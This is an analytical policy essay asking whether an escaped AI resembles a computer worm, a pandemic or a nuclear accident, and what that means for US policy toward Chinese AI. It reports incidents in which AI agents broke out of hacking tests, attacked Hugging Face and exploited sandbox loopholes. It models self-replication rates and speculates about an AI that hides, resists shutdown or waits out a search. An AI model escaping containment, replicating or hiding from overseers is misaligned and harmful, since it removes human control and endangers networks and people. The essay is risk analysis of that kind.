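A worm carries out its instructions whether or not they suit the circumstances. NotPetya's makers designed it to ruin the computers it infected, which limited its spread. The Morris worm did limited damage partly because Morris hadn't intended any. Computer experts told GAO that a few changes to it would have let it erase files or go unnoticed for weeks.

An AI with an aim of its own could behave quite differently from a worm. If staying in operation helped it achieve that aim, it would have a reason to keep the infected computers working and avoid attention. It could also ignore thousands of easy targets and concentrate on one valuable system. The damage might be much greater than one would expect from the number of infected computers.

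Having an aim doesn't always make a system more dangerous, though. The system might not need copies of itself, and it might stop once it achieved its aim. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face to learn about a scoring program, and they showed no sign of trying to infect as many computers as possible. A worm is therefore a good model of how quickly harm can cross a network, but a poor one for predicting what an escaped AI would do.

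### Which claim do the worms support?

The history of worms mainly supports the claim that harm from an escaped AI could cross borders. Software that escaped its maker's control has harmed people in other countries, and NotPetya badly harmed Americans even though its makers were attacking Ukraine. A national border would offer little protection once an AI was loose on the internet, though the comparison doesn't show that an AI could escape or would try to spread.

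NotPetya is evidence against the claim that an AI escape would be equally dangerous to the United States wherever it happened. The worm would have hurt Americans much more if it had first spread through software that most American companies used. An escaped AI's starting point might matter less than a worm's, but the laboratory's location would still affect which networks the AI reached first and how soon Americans heard about the escape.

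The worms give the dependence claim only limited support. American companies could have avoided much of NotPetya's damage without Russia's help by dividing up their networks and protecting administrators' passwords, though they could have done less about losses that reached them through infected suppliers. The claim would be more plausible for an adaptive AI that could find new weaknesses faster than Americans could fix them. Guan and colleagues tested their worm without active defenders, so their experiment doesn't show whether an AI could do this.

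## Is an escaped AI like a pandemic?

The worst computer worms have mostly caused financial losses. Pandemics kill people on a huge scale, and no government wants one, so in those respects they are closer than worms to what people fear from a loss of control over AI. An escaped system might help somebody make a dangerous virus, but the comparison here is about whether the system itself would spread and do harm like one.

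### The reproduction number

Epidemiologists describe how easily a disease spreads by its reproduction number, R, which is the average number of new cases each case causes. If R is 2, one case leads to two, those two lead to four, and the tenth generation has $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ cases. If R is 0.9, the expected number of cases in the tenth generation is $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$, so the outbreak will probably have died out.

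R changes with circumstances. Early in the SARS epidemic of 2002–03, each patient infected about three others. Hospitals then isolated patients, and health officials quarantined the patients' contacts. This pushed R below 1 and ended the epidemic without a vaccine or a specific treatment.

For copies of an AI system, R would be the number of further copies that each copy sets up before it stops running. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, built a mathematical model with the necessary parts. In each period a copy tries to set up others. It succeeds with probability $q$, and each success adds $\kappa$ copies on average. Meanwhile a fraction $\mu$ of all copies disappears because defenders find them or their money runs out. A copy therefore lasts $1/\mu$ periods on average, and

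$$R = \frac{\kappa q}{\mu}$$

Suppose each copy of the AI tries to copy itself once a day and succeeds 10 percent of the time. If defenders remove 20 percent of the copies each day, R, the average number of new copies each copy makes before it is removed, is 0.5 and the copies die out. If they remove only 5 percent, R is 2 and the number of copies grows.

Better hacking and slower detection would raise R, but large weights would lower it because few computers could run the model. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* quotes an expert who thinks a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos can't currently replicate because of the resources it would need. If he is right, R for such a model is close to zero, even if it is very good at hacking.

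### Why R might rise as copies multiply

A disease usually slows down as it spreads, because fewer people remain who can catch it. Crawley and Tanaka argue that AI agents could do the opposite if they cooperated. In their model, agents divide up the search for a way into a computer and share what they find, so larger groups succeed more often:

$$p(N) = 1 - (1 - p_{\text{ref}})\left(\frac{N}{N_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{-\beta}$$

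Here $p(N)$ is the chance that $N$ agents succeed together, $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the chance for a tested group of size $N_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ measures how much extra agents help. In one invented example, a group of 16 succeeds 10 percent of the time but must succeed 20 percent of the time to replace its losses, so R is 0.5. Crawley and Tanaka set $\beta$ at 0.035, which means that doubling the group cuts its chance of failure by only about 2 percent. Even so, R reaches 1 at about 463 agents and about 1.4 at 10,000.

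A laboratory that tested 16 agents could therefore wrongly conclude that a much larger group would die out too. Crawley and Tanaka report that OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem, but has published results on cooperating agents in hacking-related tasks only for groups of up to 16.

The model also assumes that a larger group is no easier to detect and never runs short of computers. Both assumptions seem doubtful for an AI that needs 17 linked chips. Crawley and Tanaka explain how to relax them. They don't claim that any current system is near the threshold.

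Bad behaviour can also pass between agents without any agent copying itself. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) studied attacks that pass from one agent's memory to another's. Of 318 agents infected in 12 runs, 53 percent infected no others, while the 20 percent that infected the most caused 69 percent of the spread. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) similarly models faults passing between AI sessions. In that model, R is the number of times a faulty session hands work to another, multiplied by the chance that the fault goes with it. The weights never change, and resetting a session can clear the fault. The message boards that OpenAI's agents used in July 2026 resemble this kind of spread more than self-replication.

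When a few cases do most of the spreading, most outbreaks die out and a few become very large. If AI escapes followed this pattern, several harmless ones would be weak evidence of what the next one might do.

### SARS and the cost of silence

SARS, a severe pneumonia, appeared in the southern Chinese province of Guangdong in November 2002. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Learning from SARS* (2004), experts sent provincial officials a report on the outbreak on 27 January 2003. It was "top secret", and for three days nobody with the authority to open it was available. Chinese rules made any infectious disease a state secret until the health ministry announced it, so doctors and journalists who spoke out risked prosecution. Health officials in neighbouring Hong Kong didn't get the information.

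In February an infected doctor travelled from Guangdong to a Hong Kong hotel, where other visitors caught the virus and took it to Vietnam, Singapore and Toronto. China first officially reported the outbreak to the World Health Organization (WHO) that month but, according to GAO's *Emerging Infectious Diseases* (2004), didn't let WHO's investigators into Guangdong until 2 April.

During the SARS outbreak, some Chinese officials hid information from others in their own government. Beijing's city officials hid the scale of the outbreak from the party leadership, partly to avoid disturbing the national legislature's annual meeting. Military hospitals withheld their figures from the health ministry until mid-April. The Soviet Union's early silence about Chernobyl is a better-known example of a state hiding an accident, but it is less useful for showing how much officials can hide from one another.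 A laboratory might similarly hide an escaped AI from its own government, and then even a government that wanted to warn Washington couldn't do so.

Openness might not have been enough. According to the Institute of Medicine's account, the secret report didn't mention signs that the disease was highly contagious. The account also notes that any government would struggle to balance public health against economic stability. Still, GAO thought Vietnam's early cooperation with WHO may have helped make its outbreak less severe.

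SARS infected 8,098 people and killed 774, and about 96 percent of the cases were in Asia. GAO's *Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome* (2003) found that it had infected few people in the United States, which ended up with 27 probable cases and no deaths. Much depended on where a few infected travellers happened to go. Toronto is farther from Guangdong than Seattle is and had a serious outbreak, so distance alone doesn't explain the low number of US cases.

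### Escapes from laboratories

SARS escaped from a laboratory in Beijing in 2004. *Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2006) traces the outbreak to the National Institute of Virology. Staff treated the live virus with chemicals meant to kill it, then used the material in an ordinary laboratory without testing whether the treatment had worked. Four workers probably caught SARS there.

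One of them, a graduate student, infected her mother and a nurse. The mother died, and the nurse infected five more people. Doctors took four weeks to diagnose the student, and they first treated the nurse for other illnesses, including suspected tuberculosis. The laboratory accident had gone unnoticed for weeks, but China, which had been so secretive in 2003, notified WHO on 22 April, the day after the nurse's blood tested positive. Health officials quarantined 862 people, and the outbreak ended within a month.

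Two of the 11 cases caused all seven later infections. Each case infected about 0.64 others on average, but this average is below 1 in any outbreak that ends, so it doesn't show that the virus was harmless. The people infected in earlier laboratory accidents in Singapore and Taiwan had infected nobody else, according to WHO, and anyone who judged the danger from those two accidents would have underestimated it.

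People in Beijing relied on the chemical treatment, which didn't work, and OpenAI made a similar mistake in July 2026 when it relied on the isolation of its hacking test. Chinese models can get past such limits too. Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* cites a finding by the American company Frontier Security that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 exploited a loophole in its isolated environment during a hacking test.

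An influenza strain that appeared in China and the Soviet Union in 1977 may also have come from research. It soon spread around the world, including to the United States. Influenza viruses normally mutate constantly, but this strain was almost identical to ones from about 1950, so somebody had probably kept it frozen. Some researchers suspect a laboratory accident and others a vaccine trial that went wrong, and the question is still open. The strain's descendants circulated until 2009. Americans may similarly have to live with an escaped AI without knowing who is responsible for it.

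The origin of COVID-19, which emerged in Wuhan in late 2019, is still disputed. The virus may have passed to people from animals, perhaps at a market, or it may have escaped in a research-related accident. In 2025 a WHO advisory group found that the available evidence favoured an animal origin, but it couldn't rule out a laboratory accident, partly because China hadn't supplied information the group had requested. American intelligence agencies also disagree about the origin.

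In *The Canary in the AI Coal Mine*, the economist Kenneth Rogoff compares the break-in at Hugging Face to the "still-unproven" theory that COVID-19 came from a laboratory. The Beijing outbreak is a better comparison because investigators traced it to a laboratory.

### The duty to report

China had no international legal duty to report SARS in 2003. The International Health Regulations, the binding rules on cross-border disease, then required governments to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. WHO's members adopted a revision in 2005 that took effect in 2007. According to PAHO's *International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), it extended the rules to any potential public health emergency of international concern.

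Article 6, which a Council of the EU document reproduces, requires a government to assess events on its territory and notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing any that may become such an emergency. The government must report an event that meets at least two of four criteria: it is serious, it is unusual, it might spread abroad, or other countries might restrict travel or trade because of it.

The deadline runs from the assessment, so a government that is slow to assess an event can report it late without missing the deadline. WHO can ask a government to confirm unofficial reports, but it can't send investigators without permission or impose penalties.

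The rules partly worked for COVID-19, and the world learned of the outbreak much sooner than it had learned of SARS. Wuhan's health authority published a notice about cases of pneumonia on 31 December 2019. WHO's office in China found the notice online and asked for confirmation on 1 January, and the government replied two days later. Meanwhile, police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned his colleagues. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January, which let foreign laboratories develop tests quickly. But Chinese officials didn't confirm until 20 January that the disease spread between people, which was what other governments most needed to know.

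WHO declared an emergency on 30 January 2020, but many governments did little. An independent panel that reviewed the response called February a lost month. Faulty test kits also kept American health officials from seeing how far the virus had spread in the United States.

A duty to report AI accidents could fail in the same ways. Developers would have to recognise an accident before they could report it, and governments would need a plan for using the warning. An op-ed in The Jakarta Post cites pandemic plans as a model for AI because governments make those plans before they are certain of the danger.

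### What closing borders achieved

Travel restrictions usually delay an epidemic without preventing it. Suppose that cases in the United States double with each generation of infection (R = 2) and a restriction stops 90 percent of infected travellers. The American outbreak starts with a tenth as many cases, but it makes up the difference in $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ generations. With about five days between generations, as in the early spread of COVID-19, the restriction delays the outbreak by about 17 days. Stopping 99 percent of infected travellers would delay it by only about 33 days.

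Travel restrictions in early 2020 slowed the spread of Covid-19 between countries but did not stop it. Matteo Chinazzi and colleagues estimated that the closure of Wuhan on 23 January delayed the epidemic in the rest of mainland China by three to five days, because infected people had already left, but reduced cases exported abroad by nearly 80 percent until mid-February. From 2 February, the United States barred most foreigners who had recently been in China, but it had already confirmed its first case in January. Much of New York's first wave then came from Europe.

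Border closures work much better if R is already below 1 at home, because imported cases then start chains of infection that die out. New Zealand closed its border to most foreigners in March 2020, locked down and made returning citizens quarantine. It had very little local spread until August 2021, and most adults were vaccinated before the virus became widespread in 2022. This took nearly two years of tight border control, which is easier for an island country with few points of entry.

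The equivalent for AI would be cutting network connections to the country where a system escaped. If an escaped system had an R of 2 and made each copy in 30 to 60 minutes, as in the experiment by Air and colleagues, blocking 90 percent of its attempts to enter would delay it by two or three hours. A real system would probably face harder targets and spread more slowly, but it could also enter through a third country.

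### Exposure was shared, but harm was not equal

By March 2023, when Johns Hopkins University stopped its count, the United States had recorded about 341 COVID-19 deaths per 100,000 people. Japan had recorded about 58, New Zealand about 50 and Peru more than 660. Countries counted deaths differently, and poorer ones missed many, but this can hardly explain why the American rate was six times Japan's, especially since Japan's population is much older. Researchers still disagree about how much of the gap came from government policy and how much from people's health and behaviour.

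COVID-19 spread to both China and the United States but harmed them very unequally. China, where the virus emerged, had officially recorded only about 5,000 deaths when it lifted most restrictions in December 2022. The United States had lost about a million people by then, far more than China even if China's true number was several times higher.

This doesn't directly test the equal-danger claim, which compares the harm to Americans from accidents that begin in different countries. The 2009 influenza pandemic comes closer to doing so. American officials identified the new strain in California that April and reported it to WHO within days, but by June it had reached more than 70 countries. When a virus spreads that easily, openness in the country that finds it may not stop it. SARS was easier to contain, so early cooperation mattered more.

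The country of origin might therefore matter most if an AI's R was only slightly above 1, since early warning could be enough to bring R below 1. If the AI spread very fast, even an honest warning from a friendly government might come too late to stop it.

### Putting the five questions to the comparison

The five questions give mixed answers.

| Question | Pandemic | Escaped AI |
|---|---|---|
| How does it spread? | Through infected people, often on aircraft | Through networks, to computers that can run it |
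| Does distance weaken it? | Little, where air travel is heavy | Hardly at all |
| Does it adapt? | By mutation, without foresight | Perhaps by planning |
| Who can stop it? | The country of origin early on; later, each country can limit its own losses | The developer while it runs the system; later, whoever controls the computers it uses |
| Is there a reason to hide it? | Yes: trade, travel and political embarrassment | Yes: the same, plus commercial and military secrets |

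An AI is easier to contain than a pandemic in one respect, because it needs particular computers to run. Shutting down a data centre costs less than quarantining millions of infected people, if officials know the AI is running there.

However, an escaped AI could be harder to find than a sick person. Isolating the sick worked against SARS because patients rarely infected others before they had obvious symptoms, whereas people with COVID-19 often infected others before they felt ill. An AI that tried to avoid attention would be more like COVID-19 and might go unnoticed until it did something harmful.

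Computers also have nothing quite like immunity. People who have had a disease often resist it later. When an influenza strain returned in 1977, most people over about 25 escaped it because they had been exposed to related strains in childhood. A software patch gives similar protection against one weakness, but an AI worm like the one built by Guan and colleagues can look for another. COVID-19 vaccines were developed unusually fast, in less than a year, but a year would be far too long to wait for a defense if an AI's copies multiplied within hours.

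A virus can evolve to evade immunity, but it can't anticipate what health officials will do next. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a replicating system that hides its operations and resists attempts to shut it down. An escaped AI might, for example, stay inactive until officials announced that the search was over. This is conjecture, since no system has yet escaped and replicated on its own initiative.

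If an escaped AI could sustain a reproduction number (R) above 1, the comparison with a pandemic would strongly support the claim that an escape in any country could reach the United States. In 2003, the WHO regarded every country with an international airport as at potential risk from SARS, and an internet connection would expose a country to an escaped AI in much the same way.

The comparison to a pandemic supports the claim that a loss of control over AI is equally dangerous to the United States wherever it happens, but only if the AI spreads too fast for early warning to help. When early warning could help, SARS is evidence against the claim, because the time other countries had to prepare depended on what Chinese officials chose to disclose.

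The pandemic comparison also counts against the dependence claim in its full form. Americans couldn't control whether COVID-19 reached them, but better preparation at home could have saved many of them. The claim would be stronger for an AI that adapted to each defence, because measures like those that protected New Zealand might stop working before anyone developed the equivalent of a vaccine.

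## Is an escaped AI like a nuclear accident?

After the Chernobyl explosion in 1986, people in the nuclear industry began to say that an accident anywhere is an accident everywhere. The saying resembles the shared-vulnerability argument, but it is true mostly of an accident's effects on politics and regulation. Radiation from the two worst reactor accidents, at Chernobyl and Fukushima, reached the United States but did very little harm there. In one respect, a reactor accident is more like a loss of control over AI than a worm or a pandemic is, because people lose control of a valuable machine that they built and meant to keep using.

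### What happened at Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986, operators at Chernobyl, in what is now northern Ukraine, were testing a reactor at low power. UNSCEAR, the United Nations committee that assesses the effects of radiation, reported in *Health effects due to radiation from the Chernobyl accident* (2011) that the operators ran the reactor improperly, that it had design flaws, and that an uncontrollable power surge led to explosions that destroyed it. The operators had disabled some of its safety systems for the test, much as OpenAI switched off its models' safeguards for the hacking test of July 2026. The reactor released radioactive material for about ten days. The wind carried it north and west at first, and later in every direction.

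Soviet officials evacuated the neighbouring town of Pripyat the next day, but they announced nothing to the rest of the country or to other governments. On the morning of 28 April, a worker at Sweden's Forsmark nuclear power station, about 1,100 kilometres away, set off a radiation alarm. The Swedes first looked for a leak in their own plant. When other places in Sweden also reported contamination, they used weather records to trace it to the Soviet Union, and their diplomats asked Moscow for an explanation. Soviet television broadcast a short statement that evening, nearly three days after the explosion.

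Americans had to wait longer for details. When US Energy Department officials met in Washington, DC, on 5 May to discuss the Chernobyl accident, they had little information and "a great deal of confusion", according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory (1988). That day, the Environmental Protection Agency's monitoring network first measured fallout from the accident in the United States, in the rain and air of Oregon and Washington state.

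### How the harm faded with distance

UNSCEAR estimates that the average dose fell sharply from one group of people to the next. Millisieverts (mSv) measure the dose to the whole body, and people receive about 2.4 mSv a year from natural sources. Milligrays (mGy) measure the radiation a single organ absorbs. The thyroid matters most here because it collects radioactive iodine, which people took in mainly by drinking fresh milk.

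| People exposed | Number | Average whole-body dose, 1986–2005 | Average thyroid dose, 1986 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evacuees | 115,000 | 31 mSv | 490 mGy |
| Residents of contaminated areas of Ukraine, Belarus and Russia | 6.4 million | 9 mSv | 102 mGy |
| Everyone in Ukraine, Belarus and the affected part of Russia | 98 million | 1.3 mSv | 16 mGy |
| People in most of the rest of Europe | 500 million | 0.3 mSv | 1.3 mGy |

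The harm was severe close to the reactor. UNSCEAR reported to the UN General Assembly that 134 plant staff and emergency workers developed acute radiation syndrome and that 28 of them died within months. Doctors reported more than 6,000 cases of thyroid cancer between 1991 and 2005 among people who were children or adolescents in the worst-affected regions in 1986. Fifteen of these cases had proved fatal by 2005. Contaminated milk caused a substantial share of the cases.

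Over 20 years, the average person in the rest of Europe received about as much extra radiation as natural sources deliver in six or seven weeks. The highest organ dose that researchers calculated for the United States was 0.52 mSv, to the thyroids of infants in Washington state. The average evacuee's thyroid received more than 900 times as much (for this kind of radiation, a milligray and a millisievert are numerically equal). The researchers projected that contaminated food would eventually kill about 100 Americans, and thought the true number might be half or twice that. UNSCEAR declines to project deaths from such small doses because it considers the uncertainty unacceptable.

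The 500 million people in the rest of Europe received a combined dose of about 130,000 person-sieverts, slightly more than the 125,000 received by the 98 million people in the three republics. If total harm depends only on the combined dose, the accident will cause about as many cancers other than thyroid cancer in the general public outside the republics as inside them. Each person's risk rose much less outside the republics, though, and nobody can tell from the health records whether doses this small do any harm.

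Distance protected people because the Chernobyl reactor released a limited amount of material, which thinned out and fell to the ground as it travelled. The fallout landed unevenly because rain brought down much of it. Outside the Soviet Union, about 45,000 square kilometres of Europe received enough radioactive caesium to meet the Soviet definition of a contaminated area.

The accident at Fukushima in Japan followed the same pattern. Three reactors melted down after an earthquake and tsunami on 11 March 2011, and within about a week monitors on the American west coast detected traces of radioactive material from the plant. Later that month the Environmental Protection Agency found radioactive iodine in milk from Spokane, Washington, at less than one five-thousandth of the level at which food regulators would intervene. Caesium from the plant also crossed the Pacific in seawater and reached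 the shore of British Columbia by 2015, in amounts far too small to endanger swimmers.

### Why an escaped AI would not fade in the same way

A hacking agent's commands don't weaken with distance, and a copy of a model on a faraway computer is as capable as the original.

Radioactive material also decays, whereas a system that copied itself could multiply. Iodine-131 has a half-life of eight days, so only about a thousandth of it is left after 80 days. Caesium-137 has a half-life of 30 years, but it doesn't multiply or adapt to a clean-up, as an escaped AI might.

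A reactor also stays where it was built. Lovely (2026), in *We have started losing control of AI*, quotes a prediction that the weights of future agents "will not reside in any single place" where a person could shut them down. That is plausible for small models but less so for a model with a trillion parameters, which needs a specialised data centre and so would have something like a site. Even that model would resemble a reactor only in its location, because it could attack computers anywhere with an internet connection.

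The comparison with a nuclear accident fails on the point most important to the shared-vulnerability argument, which is that distance does not protect Americans. If AI accidents were like reactor accidents, Americans would have much less to fear from a laboratory in Hangzhou than from one in San Francisco, and the claim that the two are equally dangerous would be false. The effects of an accident abroad would reach the United States only in the way Chernobyl's iodine reached Oregon, in trace amounts.

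The nuclear case fits the dependence claim somewhat better. Other countries couldn't stop the Chernobyl release themselves and had to rely on the Soviet Union, which sent some 440,000 people to work at the site in 1986 and 1987. But they could protect their own people, and some did this better than the Soviet Union. Poland quickly gave out stable iodine, which fills the thyroid so that it absorbs less radioactive iodine, and many European countries took fresh milk off the market. UNSCEAR found that such measures generally reduced thyroid doses in those countries to negligible levels. In the Soviet Union, advice came too late, especially for private farmers, and children went on drinking contaminated milk.

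After the Chernobyl accident, the Poles knew what radioactive iodine does to the body and how to block it. If an escaped AI adapts to countermeasures, defenders might have no remedy that keeps working.

### Who hides an accident, and who finds out

Sweden could expose the Soviet silence about Chernobyl because instruments outside the responsible government's control can detect fallout. No instrument detects an escaped AI in the same way, and nobody in Australia noticed the break-in at the Medicare portal.

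The Soviet Union admitted to the Chernobyl accident within three days, while OpenAI took 84 days to tell the Australian government about the Medicare breach. The stakes were very different, and OpenAI volunteered the information, whereas the Soviet Union spoke only after Sweden had asked. But private companies in democracies can also be slow to admit failures. The Tokyo Electric Power Company, which operated Fukushima, didn't acknowledge until May 2011 that its reactors had melted down, and its president had told staff not to use the word "meltdown".

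The comparison between reactors and AI therefore holds up well on concealment. An escaped AI would probably be easier to hide than a reactor accident, because other countries would have nothing like the alarm at Forsmark unless the system attacked someone who was watching.

### What the industry meant by its saying

Reactor operators repeated the saying largely because they feared for their own industry. They had founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in response to Chernobyl. Its chairman in 2005, William Cavanaugh, warned members that a serious accident at any kind of plant, anywhere, could set back the revival of nuclear power by 15 or 20 years, according to Nuclear Engineering International. On the fortieth anniversary of Chernobyl, WANO (2026) still described the lesson as "an event at any one plant affects the entire industry".

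The operators had good reason to worry. Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, and the country had closed its last reactors by 1990. In 2011 Germany decided within months of the Fukushima accident to give up nuclear power, although hardly any radiation had reached it. China stopped approving new reactors for more than a year. These countries' own reactors had not become more dangerous. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences judged that, even counting the rare disasters, nuclear power has been safer than most other ways of generating electricity.

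These consequences also varied by country. France kept building reactors after Chernobyl, and public reactions to the accident seem to have been roughly proportional to the radiation people had received.

The political scientist Joseph Rees's book *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes how American utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979. INPO formally began that December, according to WANO's *our history*. A utility with a perfect record could be ruined by another company's mistake, so the utilities had a reason to inspect one another. Federal law also requires each operator to help pay for a serious accident at any other American reactor. The maximum is more than $150 million for each reactor the operator runs.

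INPO's inspectors graded plants, and the heads of the utilities learned at private meetings how their plants compared. Embarrassment in front of their peers prompted many managers to act, but not all. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room, and the utility's top executives left the next year under pressure from INPO. Rees concluded that INPO's influence depended partly on having a regulator behind it.

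AI companies are becoming hostages of each other in Rees's sense. UNIAN's *На нас чекає свій Чорнобиль*, relaying an Axios report from October 2026, says that Anthropic and OpenAI are preparing for a first AI disaster that would push governments to impose strict limits. The scenario people in the industry discuss most is a cyberattack that disrupts banks, the internet, or power and water supplies, and those Axios consulted expected one within 6 to 12 months.

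With this kind of dependence, a careless company can ruin a careful company's prospects without hurting any of the careful company's customers. The dependence claim is about whether Americans are safe, so the nuclear saying is not evidence that a Chinese AI accident would injure Americans.

### The conventions and the inspections

In September 1986, only five months after the Chernobyl explosion, governments adopted two conventions through the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear body. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident requires a government to tell other countries at once about an accident that may send a significant amount of radioactive material across a border, and to give them the information they need to predict where it will go. The other convention sets out how a country can ask for experts and equipment.

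The notification rules let the government responsible for an accident judge whether the release is significant for other countries, and they don't require it to report accidents with nuclear weapons. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, probably to the Mayak nuclear complex, but Russia denied that an accident had happened there. The amounts were too small to harm people in Europe, so Russia could perhaps have argued that the convention didn't apply.

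*Chernobyl: Its Implications for International Atomic Energy Regulation*, a note in the Michigan Journal of International Law, recommended extending the convention to every nuclear incident, even those that fall short of an accident. That idea suits AI even better than nuclear power. If OpenAI had reported the warning signs it saw before the attack on Hugging Face, other laboratories could have checked their own tests. But a laboratory that reported every near miss would reveal a lot about what its models can do.

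The operators founded WANO in Moscow on 15 May 1989, near the end of the Cold War. Its first international peer review took place at the Paks plant in Hungary in 1992. In these reviews, a team of experienced operators spends a few weeks at a plant, watching people work and asking questions, then reports to the plant's managers in confidence. WANO now has more than 125 members running more than 460 reactors.

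Peer review has clear limits. Fukushima's operator belonged to the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), but WANO's reviews did not lead it to build a high enough sea wall. Laurent Stricker, WANO's chairman at the time, admitted that the industry had been overconfident. According to Physics Today's *Nuclear safety chief calls for reform* (2011), WANO had applied the lessons of earlier disasters to running reactors but not yet to designing them.

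The 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety works in a similar way. Governments report on their own plants every three years and question one another about the reports, but nobody can impose a penalty. After Fukushima, Switzerland proposed an amendment that would have required countries to bring older reactors closer to the standards for new ones. The United States and Russia were among its opponents, and in 2015 the members settled for a declaration without legal force.

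Peer review could work for AI without much trust between governments. Visiting engineers could examine how a laboratory isolates its hacking tests, and who has the authority to stop a test when an alarm goes off, without seeing any model weights. Failures in these areas let OpenAI's agents out. Competition is the main difficulty. A French reactor operator loses nothing by showing a Russian colleague how it runs a night shift, and American utilities could share freely in Rees's day because most had a regional monopoly. AI laboratories compete for the same customers worldwide, and their governments treat the technology as a military asset.

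Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American policy institute, is more hopeful. According to ITIF's summary of his China Daily article, he recommends joint research, incident reporting and shared testing, and compares them to American and Soviet cooperation on nuclear safety. There were early examples of that cooperation, such as sharing safety devices for nuclear weapons with Moscow. But the operators' association and the notification convention came after Chernobyl, so they only show that rivals will cooperate after a disaster.

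### Would an accident in China change American law?

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on the foundations of modern AI, hopes that an accident would get leaders' attention. In an interview with The Guardian, he predicted an AI "Chernobyl" late in 2026 or in 2027. Mediafax's *Afirmația surprinzătoare a unuia dintre „nașii AI”* says he meant something like a huge blackout or a week-long shutdown of the financial system, and likened the Hugging Face attack to Three Mile Island. NDTV's *Godfather Of AI Warns Of 'Chernobyl-Like' Blackout Event Soon* quotes him as saying that "we could recover from it" and that it would make world leaders "other than Trump" take notice. His comparison is about political shock, so it doesn't depend on harm spreading the way fallout does.

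A Foreign Affairs essay, summarised in Digi24's *„Norocul se poate epuiza”*, argues that the AI incidents so far are unlikely to create lasting political pressure for oversight, because they have done no large-scale damage and feel remote from most people's lives. Three Mile Island is a partial counterexample. The accident released little radiation and killed nobody, but Americans took it seriously because it was happening to them. About 140,000 people fled their homes, and American regulators and utilities substantially changed their practices.

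The American response to foreign accidents was weaker and depended on whether American reactors were similar. After Chernobyl, NRC staff found some lessons, but they concluded in *Implications of the accident at Chernobyl for safety regulation* that no rules needed to change, because American plants differed so much from Soviet ones in design and operation. According to the NRC, its existing work covered most of the issues that the staff wanted to study further.

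Fukushima was harder to dismiss, since several American plants had the same General Electric design as the reactors that melted down. In March 2012 the NRC ordered American plants to prepare for a long loss of power and told them to reassess their risks from earthquakes and floods. Gallup found that 57 percent of Americans favoured nuclear power both just before the accident and a year later.

If this pattern held for AI, an accident whose damage stayed in China would probably change little in American law. Many people would call it a Chinese accident, caused by secrecy or bad management. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *From “Soviet” to “Japanese” nuclear disasters* (2026) argues that people explained away Chernobyl by blaming Soviet communism and Fukushima by blaming Japanese "groupism", and that this kept them from seeing that such accidents could happen anywhere.

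American regulators would have a weaker excuse for treating a foreign AI accident as irrelevant than they had after Chernobyl in 1986, when they could point to differences in reactor design. Chinese and American laboratories build their models in broadly similar ways, and American companies run Chinese open-weight models on their own computers, as Hugging Face did during its investigation. An accident with one of those models would be more like Fukushima than Chernobyl, because the Fukushima reactors were of a type also used in the United States.

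An escape that blacked out an American city would have a much greater effect, wherever it began. But Congress might direct its response at China. It could ban Chinese models and tighten chip controls while leaving American laboratories' tests unchanged, even though investigators of the 2026 break-ins identified only American makers.

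## Does it matter whose laboratory loses control?

Several leading Republicans think who leads in AI matters far more than whether somebody loses control of it. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, warning that the people who build AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Soon afterwards Senator Ted Cruz of Texas said, "I'd rather they be American killer robots than Chinese killer robots". House Speaker Mike Johnson said that if Congress rushed to regulate AI, the United States would lose the race to China, which would be "a threat to every single American". President Trump wrote, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* quotes all three.

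### What the politicians are claiming

Trump denies the danger, calling the idea of AI taking over the world "a HOAX", according to The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda*. Johnson takes the danger more seriously but weighs it against the race with China. Murphy (2026), in *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*, reports that Johnson expected China to "overlap" the United States if the government began to regulate AI development. He still wanted AI executives to discuss regulation before Congress, according to Axadle's *US Politicians Back AI Development Despite Industry Warnings*.

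Cruz gave the fullest argument. El Destape's *Un senador de Texas habló sobre los peligros de la IA* reports him as saying that Chinese developers set no safety limits and that the United States is only about six months ahead. If Washington shut down its own AI industry, he said, China would catch up in that time, take a large lead and leave Americans without the tools to defend themselves. Townhall's *Ted Cruz* (2026) quotes him as saying earlier, in June, that the winning country's values "will suffuse AI", and that Chinese AI would bring surveillance, espionage, propaganda and social control.

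Cruz is mostly worried about AI that does what Beijing wants. The serious claim behind his line about robots is that a powerful AI under the Chinese government's control would endanger Americans more than one that nobody controls. There is a good case for this, because the Chinese government already has spies, an army and data centres, and a long-standing dispute with the United States over Taiwan. An escaped system would have to find its own computers and might take no interest in Americans. Governments have also abused new technology many times, while nobody has yet seen a strict loss of control.

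Some people who worry about loss of control share Cruz's fear. Scott Alexander, who supports safety rules, wrote in the Astral Codex Ten blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* that anyone who fully appreciates what superintelligence could do will be reluctant to let dictators have it.

The usual reply to Cruz is that a system nobody controls isn't on any country's side, so his preference for American robots makes sense only if they obey. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, made a similar point when he compared the AI race to a car heading for a cliff, where the winner goes over the edge, according to MeriTalk's *Rep. Casar*. And if Chinese laboratories set no safety limits, as Cruz claims, they are more likely to lose control of something dangerous, which gives Americans more reason to worry about a loss of control there.

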